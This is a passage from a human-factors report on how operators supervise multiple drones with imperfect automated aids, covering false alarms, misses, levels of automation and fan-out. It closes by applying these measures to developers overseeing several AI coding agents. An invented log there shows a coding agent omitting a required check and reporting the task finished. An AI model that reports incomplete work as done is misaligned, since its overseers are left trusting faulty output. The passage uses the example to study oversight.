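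Warning participants about failures also changes what an experiment measures. The Illinois researchers told pilots whether their aid was perfect and, if not, whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly misses, but didn't give them the error rate. The results therefore describe people who were on their guard from the start. Such a warning is reasonable for trained operators, who should know the weaknesses of their equipment. A study of how people react to unexpected failures has to leave the warning out, explain the failure afterwards and recruit new people for the next test.

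Researchers also have to choose between triggering one failure and several at once. A single failure tests how soon the operator notices it, while simultaneous failures also test how well she sets priorities. If drone 2 has a failing engine and drone 4 has lost its radio link but will fly home by itself, she should help drone 2 first. A jammed radio channel could cut off every drone in the area. The resulting queue of drones needing attention would never form if researchers tested failures one drone at a time.

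### Why first failures need many participants

If an aid gives 20 alerts in a session and 80 percent are right, four are false alarms. Only the first false alarm shows how a person responds before learning that the aid can be wrong, so each participant provides one observation of that response.

Now suppose that researchers want to know whether a new display helps people reject the first false alarm. They expect 50 percent to reject it with the old display and 75 percent with the new one. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance. A standard calculation gives these sample sizes:

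| Data used | Observations per person | People needed per display |
|---|---|---|
| First false alarm only | 1 | 58 |
| All four, if a person's responses were unrelated | 4 | 15 |
| All four, if a person's responses have a correlation of 0.3 | 4 | 28 |

Using all four false alarms reduces the required sample by half or more, but it measures something different, because by the second alarm the operator knows the aid makes mistakes. The middle row is also too optimistic, because people who reject one false alarm tend to reject others. Four responses from one person therefore contain less information than one response from each of four people.

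A study of first failures thus needs 116 people to compare two displays, and 776 if the expected improvement is only from 50 to 60 percent. With 12 participants, the number in the MAUVE experiment on waiting, the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use. If six of them rejected the false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. Larger samples are possible, as Wohleber reports a multi-drone simulation with 131 participants that varied the aid's reliability and tested how performance changed with time on task.

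The position of the errors needs as much thought as their number. If the four false alarms fall at random among the 20 alerts, the first comes at about the fourth alert on average, and for one participant in five the first alert is false, so many participants would never have a chance to trust the aid.

If researchers fix the first false alarm at alert 12 for everyone, all four errors fall within the last nine alerts, and the aid is only 56 percent reliable during that part of the session. Participants would see a perfect aid suddenly become a poor one. Researchers can avoid this by running a longer session or by including only one error, which makes the aid 95 percent reliable overall. One late error is the better choice for a test of first failures.

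### Reliance and compliance

Misses and false alarms should damage trust in different ways. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished reliance, what people do while an alert is silent, from compliance, what they do when it sounds. According to Chen and colleagues, Levinthal and Wickens (2006) defined reliance as assuming that a system is working normally while the alert is silent, and compliance as tending to agree with an alert.

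Suppose an aid monitors drone 4's engine. An operator who relies on the aid works on drone 2 without checking drone 4's gauges. If the aid misses a few faults, she will start checking the gauges, which leaves less time for drone 2. An operator who complies with the aid turns to drone 4 as soon as the alert sounds. After several false alerts, she may finish her work on drone 2 first, even when drone 4's engine is failing.

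The simplest theory is that misses reduce only reliance and false alarms reduce only compliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this in two experiments where each pilot flew one drone in the Illinois simulator. More misses made pilots worse at their other tasks, and more false alarms made them respond less well to system failures. Chen and colleagues describe the two effects as relatively independent, but *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that false alarms had also seemed to reduce reliance, though the experiments were too weak to establish it.

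The 2005 experiment added eye tracking. Its 39 student pilots each flew one drone with no aid, a perfect aid or one of two aids that the experiment's developers rated 60 percent reliable. One of these made three false alarms and one miss, while the other made three misses and one false alarm.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, pilot busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
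| Response time, pilot busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, pilot busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Response time, simple flight | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, simple flight | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Other ground targets found, simple flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, yet they detected no more failures. When their aid sounded an alert, they looked as promptly as pilots with a perfect aid. This fits the theory that misses lower reliance but leave compliance intact.

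Pilots whose aid mostly raised false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then about seven more to confirm that the failure was real. When no alert was sounding, they looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. The false alarms had also made them doubt that the aid would alert them when something failed.

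Each group had only about ten pilots, so some of these differences are uncertain. The differences in ground targets found could easily have arisen by chance, but the evidence for slower looks after false alarms is much stronger.

Dixon and colleagues designed a stronger test in which the aids made far more errors. The task didn't involve a drone. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One imperfect aid raised 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms.

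People steered worse with either imperfect aid. The average error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, compared with 98 to 131 for people with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids could have been chance. The researchers measured steering only before any alert or failure, and they found the same pattern in trials where nothing happened. People who had heard many false alarms were evidently checking the gauge even when the aid was silent, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

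Students whose aid gave false alarms accepted 35 percent of them. Those whose aid missed failures eventually found about 95 percent of the failures it missed. Sensitivity, a score that rises when people report more real failures and fewer imaginary ones, was 3.0 with no aid, 2.6 with the aid that missed failures and 2.0 with the aid that gave false alarms.

This is fairly strong evidence that false alarms can do more harm than an equal number of misses. Whether they do in practice depends on the consequences of a miss, which are more serious for an operator who loses a drone by overlooking an engine fire than for a student who loses a point by overlooking a gauge. Designers may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one such loss, as long as they allow for the slower responses that follow.

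Some alerts fit neither category. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lees and Lee of legitimate alerts that required no action. These alerts increased trust and made people more likely to comply with later ones. For example, a drone might warn of a threat area that it will pass safely anyway. The operator can see why the warning appeared, so the aid doesn't seem broken. Researchers should log such alerts separately, because counting them as false alarms would hide their different effect.

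People also differ in whether an aid's false alarms or its misses harm them more. In a study by Chen and Terrence, participants rated how well they could control their attention. False alarms did more harm to those who rated themselves highly, because they stopped using the aid, while misses did more harm to those with low ratings, who depended on it too much. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more people with high ratings, the resulting difference between groups may look like an effect of the aid.

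### Wrong plans and wrong targets

A planner or target recogniser draws the operator's attention and also gives her an answer, so she can make an error by accepting a wrong one. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Manzey and others in which software diagnosed faults in a simulated control task. The software improved performance overall, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

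Pilots are also slow to abandon a plan that no longer fits. In a study by Muthard and Wickens, pilots detected only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. They failed to revise more often with an unreliable aid than with no aid. This suggests a useful script for a drone testbed, in which the planner proposes a good route, the operator accepts it, and a threat area later appears across it. The script tests whether she keeps checking advice after accepting it.

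The timing of advice can change whether people rely on it too little or too much. Dzindolet and others found that people who judged a picture before seeing the software's answer tended to keep their own judgement, even when the software was better. When the answer appeared with the picture, people tended to rely on it too much. Researchers should therefore present advice at the same point as the real system would, and record whether the operator had already decided.

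The errors also need to be realistically hard to detect. People tend to reject even a reliable aid after it misses a target in plain view. If the scripted errors are all obvious, participants will catch them and may distrust good advice afterwards, but if they are all subtle, participants may never find out that the aid was wrong. A short trial without the aid can show how hard each picture is, so that experimenters can divide the easy and hard ones fairly between conditions.

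Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, used a drone simulator in which software searched for military targets alongside the operator. Dixon and colleagues summarise a 2005 report by the same three researchers, in which the target recogniser was unreliable and the alerts for system failures were perfect. False alarms about targets disrupted the pilots' other tasks at least as much as missed targets did. False alarms are thus disruptive in target recognition as well as in warnings about engines and gauges.

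### Is an aid below 70 percent reliability worse than none?

In a 2005 report and a 2007 article, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies of imperfect alerts and similar aids. They concluded that people did worse with an aid than without one if it was less than about 70 percent reliable. This figure is unrelated to the 70 percent ceiling on how busy an operator should be.

The Illinois results suggest how a poor aid can do harm even when pilots are free to ignore it. An alert sounds whether or not the pilot wants to hear it, and deciding whether to believe it takes time. An aid that sometimes misses failures also gives pilots a reason to watch the gauges more closely than they would without it.

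The same results show that the rule depends on workload. Aids below the supposed limit harmed pilots' performance during hard periods but helped with the gauges during easy ones. When pilots were busy with a target, they detected 92 percent of failures with no aid and only 42 or 58 percent with the two 60-percent aids. In simple flight, pilots detected every failure in all conditions, and those with imperfect aids took less than half as long to respond as those with no aid.

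The type of error an aid makes also matters. In the experiment with a single gauge, people whose aid gave false alarms recognised failures significantly less well than people with no aid. People whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from those with no aid in recognising failures, but their steering error was higher, so the aid may still have made them worse off overall.

A larger difficulty is that a single accuracy percentage doesn't adequately describe an aid. Both imperfect aids in that experiment were right in 60 percent of trials, but one detected every failure and the other detected only one in five. Half of the trials contained a failure, so an aid that never sounded an alert would have been right 50 percent of the time.

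With rare failures, the percentage becomes even less informative. Suppose that software checks a drone's engine 1,000 times and there is a real fault on ten of those occasions. It catches nine of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the normal checks:

| | Real fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 50 |
| Silence | 1 | about 940 |

The software is right about 95 percent of the time, far above the limit, but software that never gave an alert would be right 99 percent of the time. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, or 15 percent, are genuine, so the operator may soon respond as slowly as the Illinois pilots did.

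A reliability of 70 percent is therefore a sensible warning level for experiments with frequent failures and busy people, but a poor rule for approving an aid. Researchers should report the share of problems the aid catches and the share of its alerts that are genuine. They should also test a group without the aid, in both quiet and busy periods, because no percentage can show whether people would have done better without it.

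Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people depend more on highly accurate aids and are therefore more likely to accept the aids' occasional errors. An aid that is right 99 percent of the time may be much better on average and still produce the worst response to a single failure. Researchers who measure only average scores or only responses to the first failure may therefore choose the wrong aid.

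### Does it matter that most of the evidence comes from one drone?

The detailed figures on gaze and response times come from pilots with one drone, and the clearest test of reliance and compliance used no drone. There is less evidence from studies with several vehicles, but it mostly agrees with these findings. Dixon and colleagues note that Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects of false alarms in an experiment with several drones.

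Chen and Barnes (2012) gave people a software assistant called RoboLeader, which recommended new routes for a team of ground robots. In one experiment its recommendations were either 60 or 90 percent reliable, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, so it matters for an assistant that coordinates a team as well as for a simple alarm.

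De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) got a more favourable result in a simulation with both air and ground vehicles. A target recogniser had low, medium or high reliability, and people working with it did better overall than either people or the software alone. Perhaps a wrong label does less harm than a false alarm because the operator is already looking at the picture when the label appears. If so, even a weak aid can be useful when its advice is quick to check.

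False alarms could be more harmful with several drones than with one, partly because there would be more of them. If each drone's aid raises a false alarm every ten minutes, an operator hears six an hour with one drone and thirty with five. Each alarm also takes longer to check if she first has to select the drone and recall what it was doing.

These checks reduce fan-out. In the running example, each drone has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30, which gives a fan-out of five. If each drone also raises one false alarm per round and the operator spends 10 seconds checking it, the drone takes up 40 seconds of her time:

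fan-out = 120 ÷ (30 + 10) + 1 = 4

One small error per round has cost her a quarter of the other drones she could look after, before any loss of trust.

Distrust may also spread from one drone to the rest. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice gave 36 people two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an aid that had its own level of reliability. They tested whether people would trust each aid according to its record or form one opinion of the whole system. The data suggested that participants did not judge the aids separately.

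That experiment had only one drone. In a fleet, repeated false alarms from drone 2's faulty sensor may slow the operator's response to a genuine alert from drone 4. Researchers can test this by confining the errors to one drone's aid and comparing responses to the other drones with those of a group whose aids all work. They should repeat the test with the errors on a different drone, in case operators were paying less attention to drone 4 because of its task.

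The remaining difference between flying one drone and supervising several is workload. The Illinois pilots coped with bad alerts in simple flight, but not when they were also inspecting a target. An operator with several drones will more often be busy when an alert sounds. The one-drone figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the kind of harm an aid can do, but they may underestimate how large that harm is in a busy fleet. The operator of a quiet fleet of delivery drones might respond as well as the pilots did in simple flight, if she was still paying attention.

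## Comparing ways to divide the work between operator and automation

Even an automated aid that never fails can help or hinder the operator, depending on which parts of the job it takes over. It may suggest an action, act unless the operator objects, plan for the whole team, or step in only when the operator falls behind. To compare these designs fairly, researchers should give every group the same fleet and scripted events and equally thorough training, and vary only one feature of the aid.

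### Telling a better interface from a smarter vehicle

A new control station often arrives together with more capable vehicles, and either could explain a gain in performance. These invented results show how many targets a team finds with each combination:

| | Old vehicles | New vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 8 | 14 |
| Operator with old interface | 16 | 20 |
| Operator with new interface | 18 | 22 |

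Researchers who tested only the complete old system and the complete new one would report a gain of six targets, but four of those come from the vehicles and two from the interface. Compared with the top row, in which the vehicles fly the mission alone, an operator using the old interface adds eight targets with the old vehicles and six with the new ones.

Researchers who measure both times in the fan-out equation can also tell which one changed the fan-out. In the running example, the fan-out rises from five to six if an interface cuts the interaction time from 30 seconds to 24, or if a smarter vehicle raises the neglect time from 120 seconds to 150.

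Changing only one feature at a time can be difficult, even in a small experiment. Ruff and Calhoun describe a test of three ways to switch between the cameras of two distant drones. In the first, the picture cut straight to the new camera. In the second, the view pulled out to a computer-generated overview, stayed there for two seconds and then zoomed in automatically. In the third, the operator could move the overview around and choose when to zoom in. The overview helped people decide where to point the new camera, and the results favoured letting them control it. But people with control could also study the overview for longer, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that a longer automatic overview might have worked as well.

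The score also has to match the goals that participants pursue. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people used software to plan missions for several drones. Plans scored best on target value and mission time when people could not change the software's priorities. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered factors the score left out, such as risk. Their lower-scoring plans may have been worse, or they may have been better on those unmeasured factors.

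### Fixed levels of automation

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception with one, two and four simulated drones. The automated aid was always right for some of the twelve participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with either of the other two methods.

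A likely reason is that management by consent spares the operator the work of finding a solution but still makes her look at each one before it takes effect. However, she has to answer every proposal. If each drone makes two proposals a minute and each takes her five seconds to check, six drones fill all her time. Management by exception avoids this limit because the software goes ahead when she doesn't answer. In MAUVE, the veto aid did best on several measures, although its users hit more friendly targets. One level of automation is therefore unlikely to be best for all fleets.

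In two US Air Force evaluations with MIIIRO, participants preferred to respond manually instead of relying on the automation, which makes management by exception difficult to test. If, for example, the software waits 15 seconds before it acts but most operators decide within eight, the software hardly ever acts, and the session in practice tests management by consent or manual control. The log should record whether the operator or the software made each decision, so that researchers can check whether the levels of automation differed in use as well as in design.

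The preference is also hard to interpret. Participants may have distrusted the software, or they may have had time to spare. Repeating the session with more events would help distinguish these explanations, because operators who trust the software should leave more decisions to it as they get busier.

Automation saves time only if operators can check its answers faster than they can work them out themselves. Ruff and Calhoun report that in the first experiment with ALOA, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking whether the imperfect aid was right.

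In a second ALOA experiment, the researchers set the automation level for task allocation and route planning separately, each to low or high. People finished both tasks faster when the levels matched than when they differed. Matching levels also gave better results in a follow-up with harder and more frequent tasks.

Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which the operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, someone who has just let the software assign the tasks may expect it to plan the routes as well, and wait for it to do so. Combining the levels that worked best for each task in separate experiments is therefore risky, and researchers need to test the combination too.

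### Calling a prepared plan

Delegation lets the operator choose how much to hand over to the automation each time she gives an order. She can call a play, as in IMPACT, or give one vehicle detailed instructions. If she needs 10 seconds to send each of four drones along a road, a play that takes 12 seconds to call saves her 28 seconds.

Parasuraman, Squire, Miller and colleagues tested this idea in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directs up to eight robots against an opposing team of equal size. They compared people who could only call plays, people who could only place waypoints and people who could do both. Having both options generally worked better than having only one. When an opponent does something the plays do not cover, an operator who can place waypoints can still respond.

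Flexibility adds work for the operator, who must decide how to give an order as well as what to order. Plays also take time to design, and they help only in situations the designers foresaw. Clare and colleagues argue that a fixed set of plays may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. To test this, researchers should include some events that no play fits, because a script in which every event has a matching play would make the design look better than it is.

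The results come from games, where a player who loses a robot loses only points. An operator of real aircraft might prefer the slower instructions that give her closer control.

### Automation that switches on when the operator falls behind

Adaptive automation changes its level during the mission. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists several possible triggers for a change: a mission event, the operator's performance, physiological signals, a model that predicts when the operator will struggle, or a combination of these. An event trigger is easy to program but does not depend on how well the operator is coping. Warnings can also be adaptive, as with alerts that depend on the operator's gaze.

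In the main experiment, sixteen young adults supervised one drone and one ground vehicle for five minutes at a time. They identified 20 targets from the drone, dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle, listened for their own call sign and answered questions about the mission. They also had to notice when symbols moved on the map, which happened eight times. People had done this badly in the team's first experiment, noticing 35 percent of the moves while working on the drone task and 13 percent when the ground vehicle needed help at the same moment.

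Each person flew missions under three conditions:

- **Manual:** no aid.
- **Static:** software began identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission, for everyone.
- **Adaptive:** the same software came on at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves.

The static condition is essential because comparing adaptive automation only with manual work would not show whether a benefit came from the adaptation or simply from having automation. Both static and adaptive automation improved situation awareness and detection of the moves, and reduced workload. Detection and workload improved significantly more with adaptive automation than with static automation.

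It is unclear why the adaptive aid had an advantage over the static one. Participants flew 64 adaptive missions, four each, and the aid stayed off in only four of the 64. In the other 60, they got the same aid at the same moment, with the same announcement, as in the static condition. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same results when they left out the participants whose aid had stayed off. The advantage therefore can't come from fitting help to the person's needs, and may be due to chance or to some unnoticed difference between the missions. The evidence that the aid itself helped is much stronger.

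A better test would set the threshold so that about half of the participants get the aid. Researchers could then pair each participant who gets it with someone in a control group who gets the aid at the same times, regardless of performance. This would keep the amount of help equal within each pair while varying whether it was given in response to need.

The trigger also needs more data than four events. An operator who notices half of all moves in the long run will notice fewer than two of four about 31 percent of the time, and so get the aid by bad luck. One who notices only 35 percent will still notice at least two of four, and so not get the aid, about 44 percent of the time. Using more events makes the trigger more accurate but delays the aid.

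Frequent switching may also confuse operators. The ALOA results suggest that people lose track of what the automation is doing when its level varies between tasks, and a level that varies from minute to minute could be even harder to follow. In this experiment, the aid changed at most once per mission, with a spoken and written announcement, so participants had little chance to become confused.

### A planner for the whole team

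In OPS-USERS, the operator specifies the tasks but never assigns them to particular vehicles. The vehicles bid for them. Each vehicle bids the number of points a task would add to its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. If a search near the coast would add 45 points to the boat's plan and 30 to a drone's, the boat gets it. The vehicles exchange bids with one another, so they can keep working if they lose contact with the control station.

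The planner proposes a new schedule when it predicts that the schedule will score at least 5 percent better than the current one. A button flashes, a sound plays, and the operator can open a screen that compares the two. There she can accept the proposal, reject it, or ask what would happen if the vehicles took on an unassigned task.

Clare and colleagues tested how much control operators should have over the planner's goals. Thirty people, nearly all without military experience, each supervised two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft in two 20-minute missions. The planner could weigh five goals: covering ground, carrying out the operator's searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had a planner with fixed priorities, ten could choose one goal at a time, and ten could choose any combination.

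The three groups did about equally well in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. People who could combine goals were better than those with fixed priorities at updating targets after new intelligence arrived, a sign of better situation awareness. They also rated their performance and confidence highest. Their utilisation was no higher, so the extra control did not visibly add to their work.

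Choosing one goal at a time had mixed effects. In the mission with changing orders, people who worked this way found more targets in the first five minutes, when the order was to search. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If violations were equally likely in every group, all three violators would be in this group only about 3 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but the researchers looked at many measures, and one could easily stand out by chance. The group also changed the planner's goals an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think the extra interaction created more opportunities for error.

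Designers must also decide how often the planner should prompt the operator. If comparing two schedules takes 15 seconds, a prompt every 30 seconds takes up half of the operator's time, and one every two minutes takes up an eighth. Cummings, Clare and Hart tested three rates of replanning in this testbed in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Rapid replanning raised workload and could lower the performance of the whole team. Operators who replanned when prompted did better than those who ignored the prompts and made frequent changes of their own.

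The right interval between prompts therefore depends on how quickly plans go out of date and how long they take to check. A threshold such as OPS-USERS's 5 percent is more sensible than a fixed timer because it ties each interruption to an expected benefit. Designers could raise the threshold when the operator is busy. They should also record the operator's unprompted changes, which in Hart's four-hour sessions took far more time than the mission required.

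### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Clare and colleagues hoped that control over the goals would make the planner easier to understand. Some participants still found it opaque, and one of those who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." An operator may select "target tracking" as the goal and still not know why one vehicle is idle. The experiment varied how much control participants had, so it can't show what an explanation would have added.

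Mercado and colleagues tested explanations with a control station modelled on IMPACT. For each mission, the software recommended two plans for a mixed team of vehicles and marked one as its first choice. Participants saw the plans alone, with the software's reasons, or with reasons, expected outcomes and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the software lacked information that the participant had, such as the commander's intentions.

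Performance and trust rose as the software displayed more information, without slower responses or higher workload. This is encouraging because the extra text could have slowed people down. But the software was wrong so often that participants had good reason to read the explanations. An operator whose planner errs once in a hundred missions may stop reading them, and then they would not help her catch that error.

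The fullest version also introduced expected outcomes and uncertainty at the same time, so either could have produced its benefit. Stowers and colleagues designed a later experiment to test them separately. This matters because designers may have room for only one of them on a crowded screen.

Researchers should count good plans accepted and bad plans rejected separately to find out whether explanations help people judge a plan or just make them trust it. If an explanation leads people to accept more good plans and more bad ones, it has only made the software more persuasive.

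### Advice on what to do next

An advising agent monitors the mission and suggests the operator's next action, but the operator decides whether to take it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a person who uses six drones to search a simulated town for missing people. The drones scan their areas autonomously and alert the operator to possible sightings. The operator checks the pictures, deals with faults and can change each area's settings, such as altitude and the confidence level required for an alert.

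Training such an agent normally takes many recorded missions. Barr and colleagues started with a few recordings and used software to vary the operators' choices, producing about 1,000 artificial missions. A model trained on these missions estimates the long-term value of each possible action. During a real session, the agent shows the operator the three actions with the highest estimates.

Forty people, mostly technology workers or computer science students with video game experience, took part in two batches. The first batch flew without the agent and supplied recordings. Each person in the second batch flew two 20-minute missions with the agent and two without, and half of them started with the agent.

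With the agent, people found 20 percent more targets and scanned 26 percent more of the area. Their workload ratings were nearly identical, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without, on a scale up to 100. The evidence is strong for the larger area but weaker for the extra targets. The p-value for targets was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

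Participants changed the search settings 6.75 times per mission with the agent, including 4.25 changes made directly on its advice, and 2.25 times without it. Much of the benefit may have come from better settings. If so, better defaults, or software that adjusts the settings itself, might achieve the same gain without taking any of the operator's attention. A third condition in which the software makes these changes automatically would show whether the operator needs to be involved in them.

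Participants also thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent and 6.8 without it. These estimates measure confidence, since everyone managed six drones in the study. In a preliminary trial, the agent's messages appeared in a separate tab, and operators busy with drone alerts often missed them. The final version put the messages and alerts in one list, in different colours.

### A mixed-reality table

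In FleetScape, the building-inspection system for which Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6, the operator wears a headset that shows her a miniature city with the drones, their routes and the surfaces they have scanned. She can zoom in on one drone and then fly it by hand, give it new waypoints or leave it on autopilot, while the others carry on by themselves.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each flew seven-minute simulated missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers froze each mission three times to ask the pilot about its progress and about the drones.

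| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss in pilots' awareness of the drones occurred between fleets of five and ten. Pilots with small fleets rearranged routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 drones they mostly left the autopilot alone and reacted to alerts. One said he no longer had the resources to improve the plan and concentrated on keeping the drones safe.

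Work per drone may have fallen because some drones ran out of inspection points, rather than because pilots were overloaded. The city had 532 points, and 15 drones at 32.1 each covered about 482 of them, or 90 percent. Olsen and Wood found the same kind of task saturation in their mazes. A test in a larger city would show whether work per drone still falls. The number of positioning failures also rose in proportion to the fleet, so the experiment can't separate the strain of watching more drones from the strain of handling more failures.

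The study had six pilots and no comparison interface, so it can't show that the table increases the number of drones a person can supervise. It is more useful for finding faults in the design. An early version automatically centred on, rotated towards and followed the selected drone. Pilots reached the drone faster but lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the final version moves the view more gently. A test of the table's benefit would require pilots to fly the same missions with an ordinary flat map and the same drones, alerts and autopilot.

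### Does automation raise capacity or make rare events harder?

Several results support using more automation. Ernst et al. cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which Hocraffer and Nam examined 27 papers on interfaces for drone swarms and concluded that more automation in the swarm seemed to improve both workload and situation awareness. In the Illinois experiments, autopilots reduced the harm from adding a second drone. Prepared tactics let one commander direct more than a hundred vehicles, which nobody could do by steering each one.

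Sceptics argue that automation removes the easy work and leaves the operator to handle the hard cases with less practice and less knowledge of what the vehicles have been doing. Three findings support part of this argument. People slowed down to check ALOA's routes, pilots lost track of 10 or 15 drones, and about half of the participants in one experiment followed a wrong diagnosis from software that helped them on average.

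Both sides can be right about the same system. Suppose that better automation lets each drone work alone for 58 minutes instead of two and a half. The problems that remain are harder, so each takes the operator two minutes instead of 30 seconds. If these times vary at random, the queueing formula used earlier for waiting drones gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 4 | 20 |
| Share of time the operator is busy | 60% | 64% |
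| Average wait for her attention | 19 s | 161 s |

The operator now supervises five times as many drones and is hardly busier. But a drone in trouble waits more than eight times as long, even if she notices every problem immediately. Any loss of alertness during the quiet periods would lengthen the wait further. The new automation would look like a success in a study that measured only workload and fleet size, but like a step back in one that measured only the response to a failure.

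Few of these experiments could have detected both effects. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper came closest because they varied fleet size, level of automation and accuracy together, but twelve people are too few to show how those factors combine. A better test would give separate groups different levels of automation and introduce one late, serious failure that the aid can't handle. Researchers would then compare the groups' routine performance before the failure and the time each group takes to notice and solve it.

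How much the failure matters depends on what a drone can do while it waits. If it can land safely by itself, a 161-second delay may only make a parcel late, and the larger fleet is probably worth that delay. If it is losing power over a crowd, the four-drone system is safer, even though it needs five times as many operators.

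## Using the method for people who supervise several AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, then reads files, writes code and runs tests on its own until it finishes or needs help. Some developers now run several at once and switch between them much as an operator switches between drones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention and links it to supervisory control, but contains no measurements.

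There is little direct evidence about people who supervise several AI agents, and it comes mainly from interviews, usage data and one small experiment. None of it establishes how many agents a person can supervise, because nobody varied the number of agents to find where performance stopped rising.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and adapted Sheridan's cycle of supervisory control to their work. A drone operator translates a plan into commands, whereas a developer's written plan usually serves as the agent's instructions. The developer may then do something else while the agent works. When it finishes, she compares the result with what she wanted. Sheridan included this check in monitoring, but the developers described it as a separate stage.

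Park and colleagues also tagged passages about supervision in 30 Reddit discussions and found 366 about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts don't show how developers divide their time, because the researchers chose discussions with many such passages and people may write most about what annoys them. Still, a testbed that leaves out review would miss a large part of the job.

### Translating the drone measures

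Each drone measure has a counterpart for agents:

| Measure | For a drone | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time until performance falls below an acceptable level | Time until the agent needs help or goes wrong |
| Activity time | Time until it stops or gets a new command | Time until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts |
| Interaction time | Time to understand a problem, solve it and send a command | Time to recall the task, read and check the output, and write the next instruction |
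| Wait time | Time a drone needs help without getting it | Time with an unanswered question, unchecked work or an unnoticed error |
| Fan-out | Drones that one person can keep working effectively | Agents that one person can keep producing acceptable work |

Wait time is the hardest to carry over. Suppose a developer is supervising three agents, and the log contains these invented entries:

| Minute | Entry |
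|---|---|
| 10 | Agent 2 leaves out an input check that the task requires |
| 14 | Agent 2 reports that it has finished |
| 16 | Developer reads the summary and accepts the work |
| 17 | Agent 3 starts to build on agent 2's code |
| 31 | A test of the combined program fails |
| 35 | Developer finds the missing check |

Agent 2's finished work waited two minutes for the developer, and a log of status changes would show only that delay. The error went unnoticed for 21 minutes, and the developer needed four more minutes to find its cause. Agent 3 spent 14 minutes building on faulty code, and a count of active agents would include that time as useful work.

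These waits also do different kinds of harm. An agent waiting for an answer usually loses only time, whereas a drone burns fuel while it circles. An unnoticed error can do more harm the longer it lasts, because other work comes to depend on it. Averaging the two kinds of wait together would hide this difference.

### How many agents people run and how often they step in

Most people seem to run few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that in 30 days of usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, 84 percent of users ran only one or two agents at a time, 11.4 percent ran three and 4.7 percent ran four or more. Even people who ran several spent most of their time running just one.

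Experienced users run somewhat more agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight usually worked with three sessions, and the most each had run at once ranged from three to eight. One described spreading small, separate problems over 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first.

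These numbers show how many agents people choose to run, not how many they can handle. A developer may run two agents because she has only two suitable tasks, and someone who runs eight may be missing many of the agents' mistakes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of activity time. It measures turns, which start when Claude Code begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

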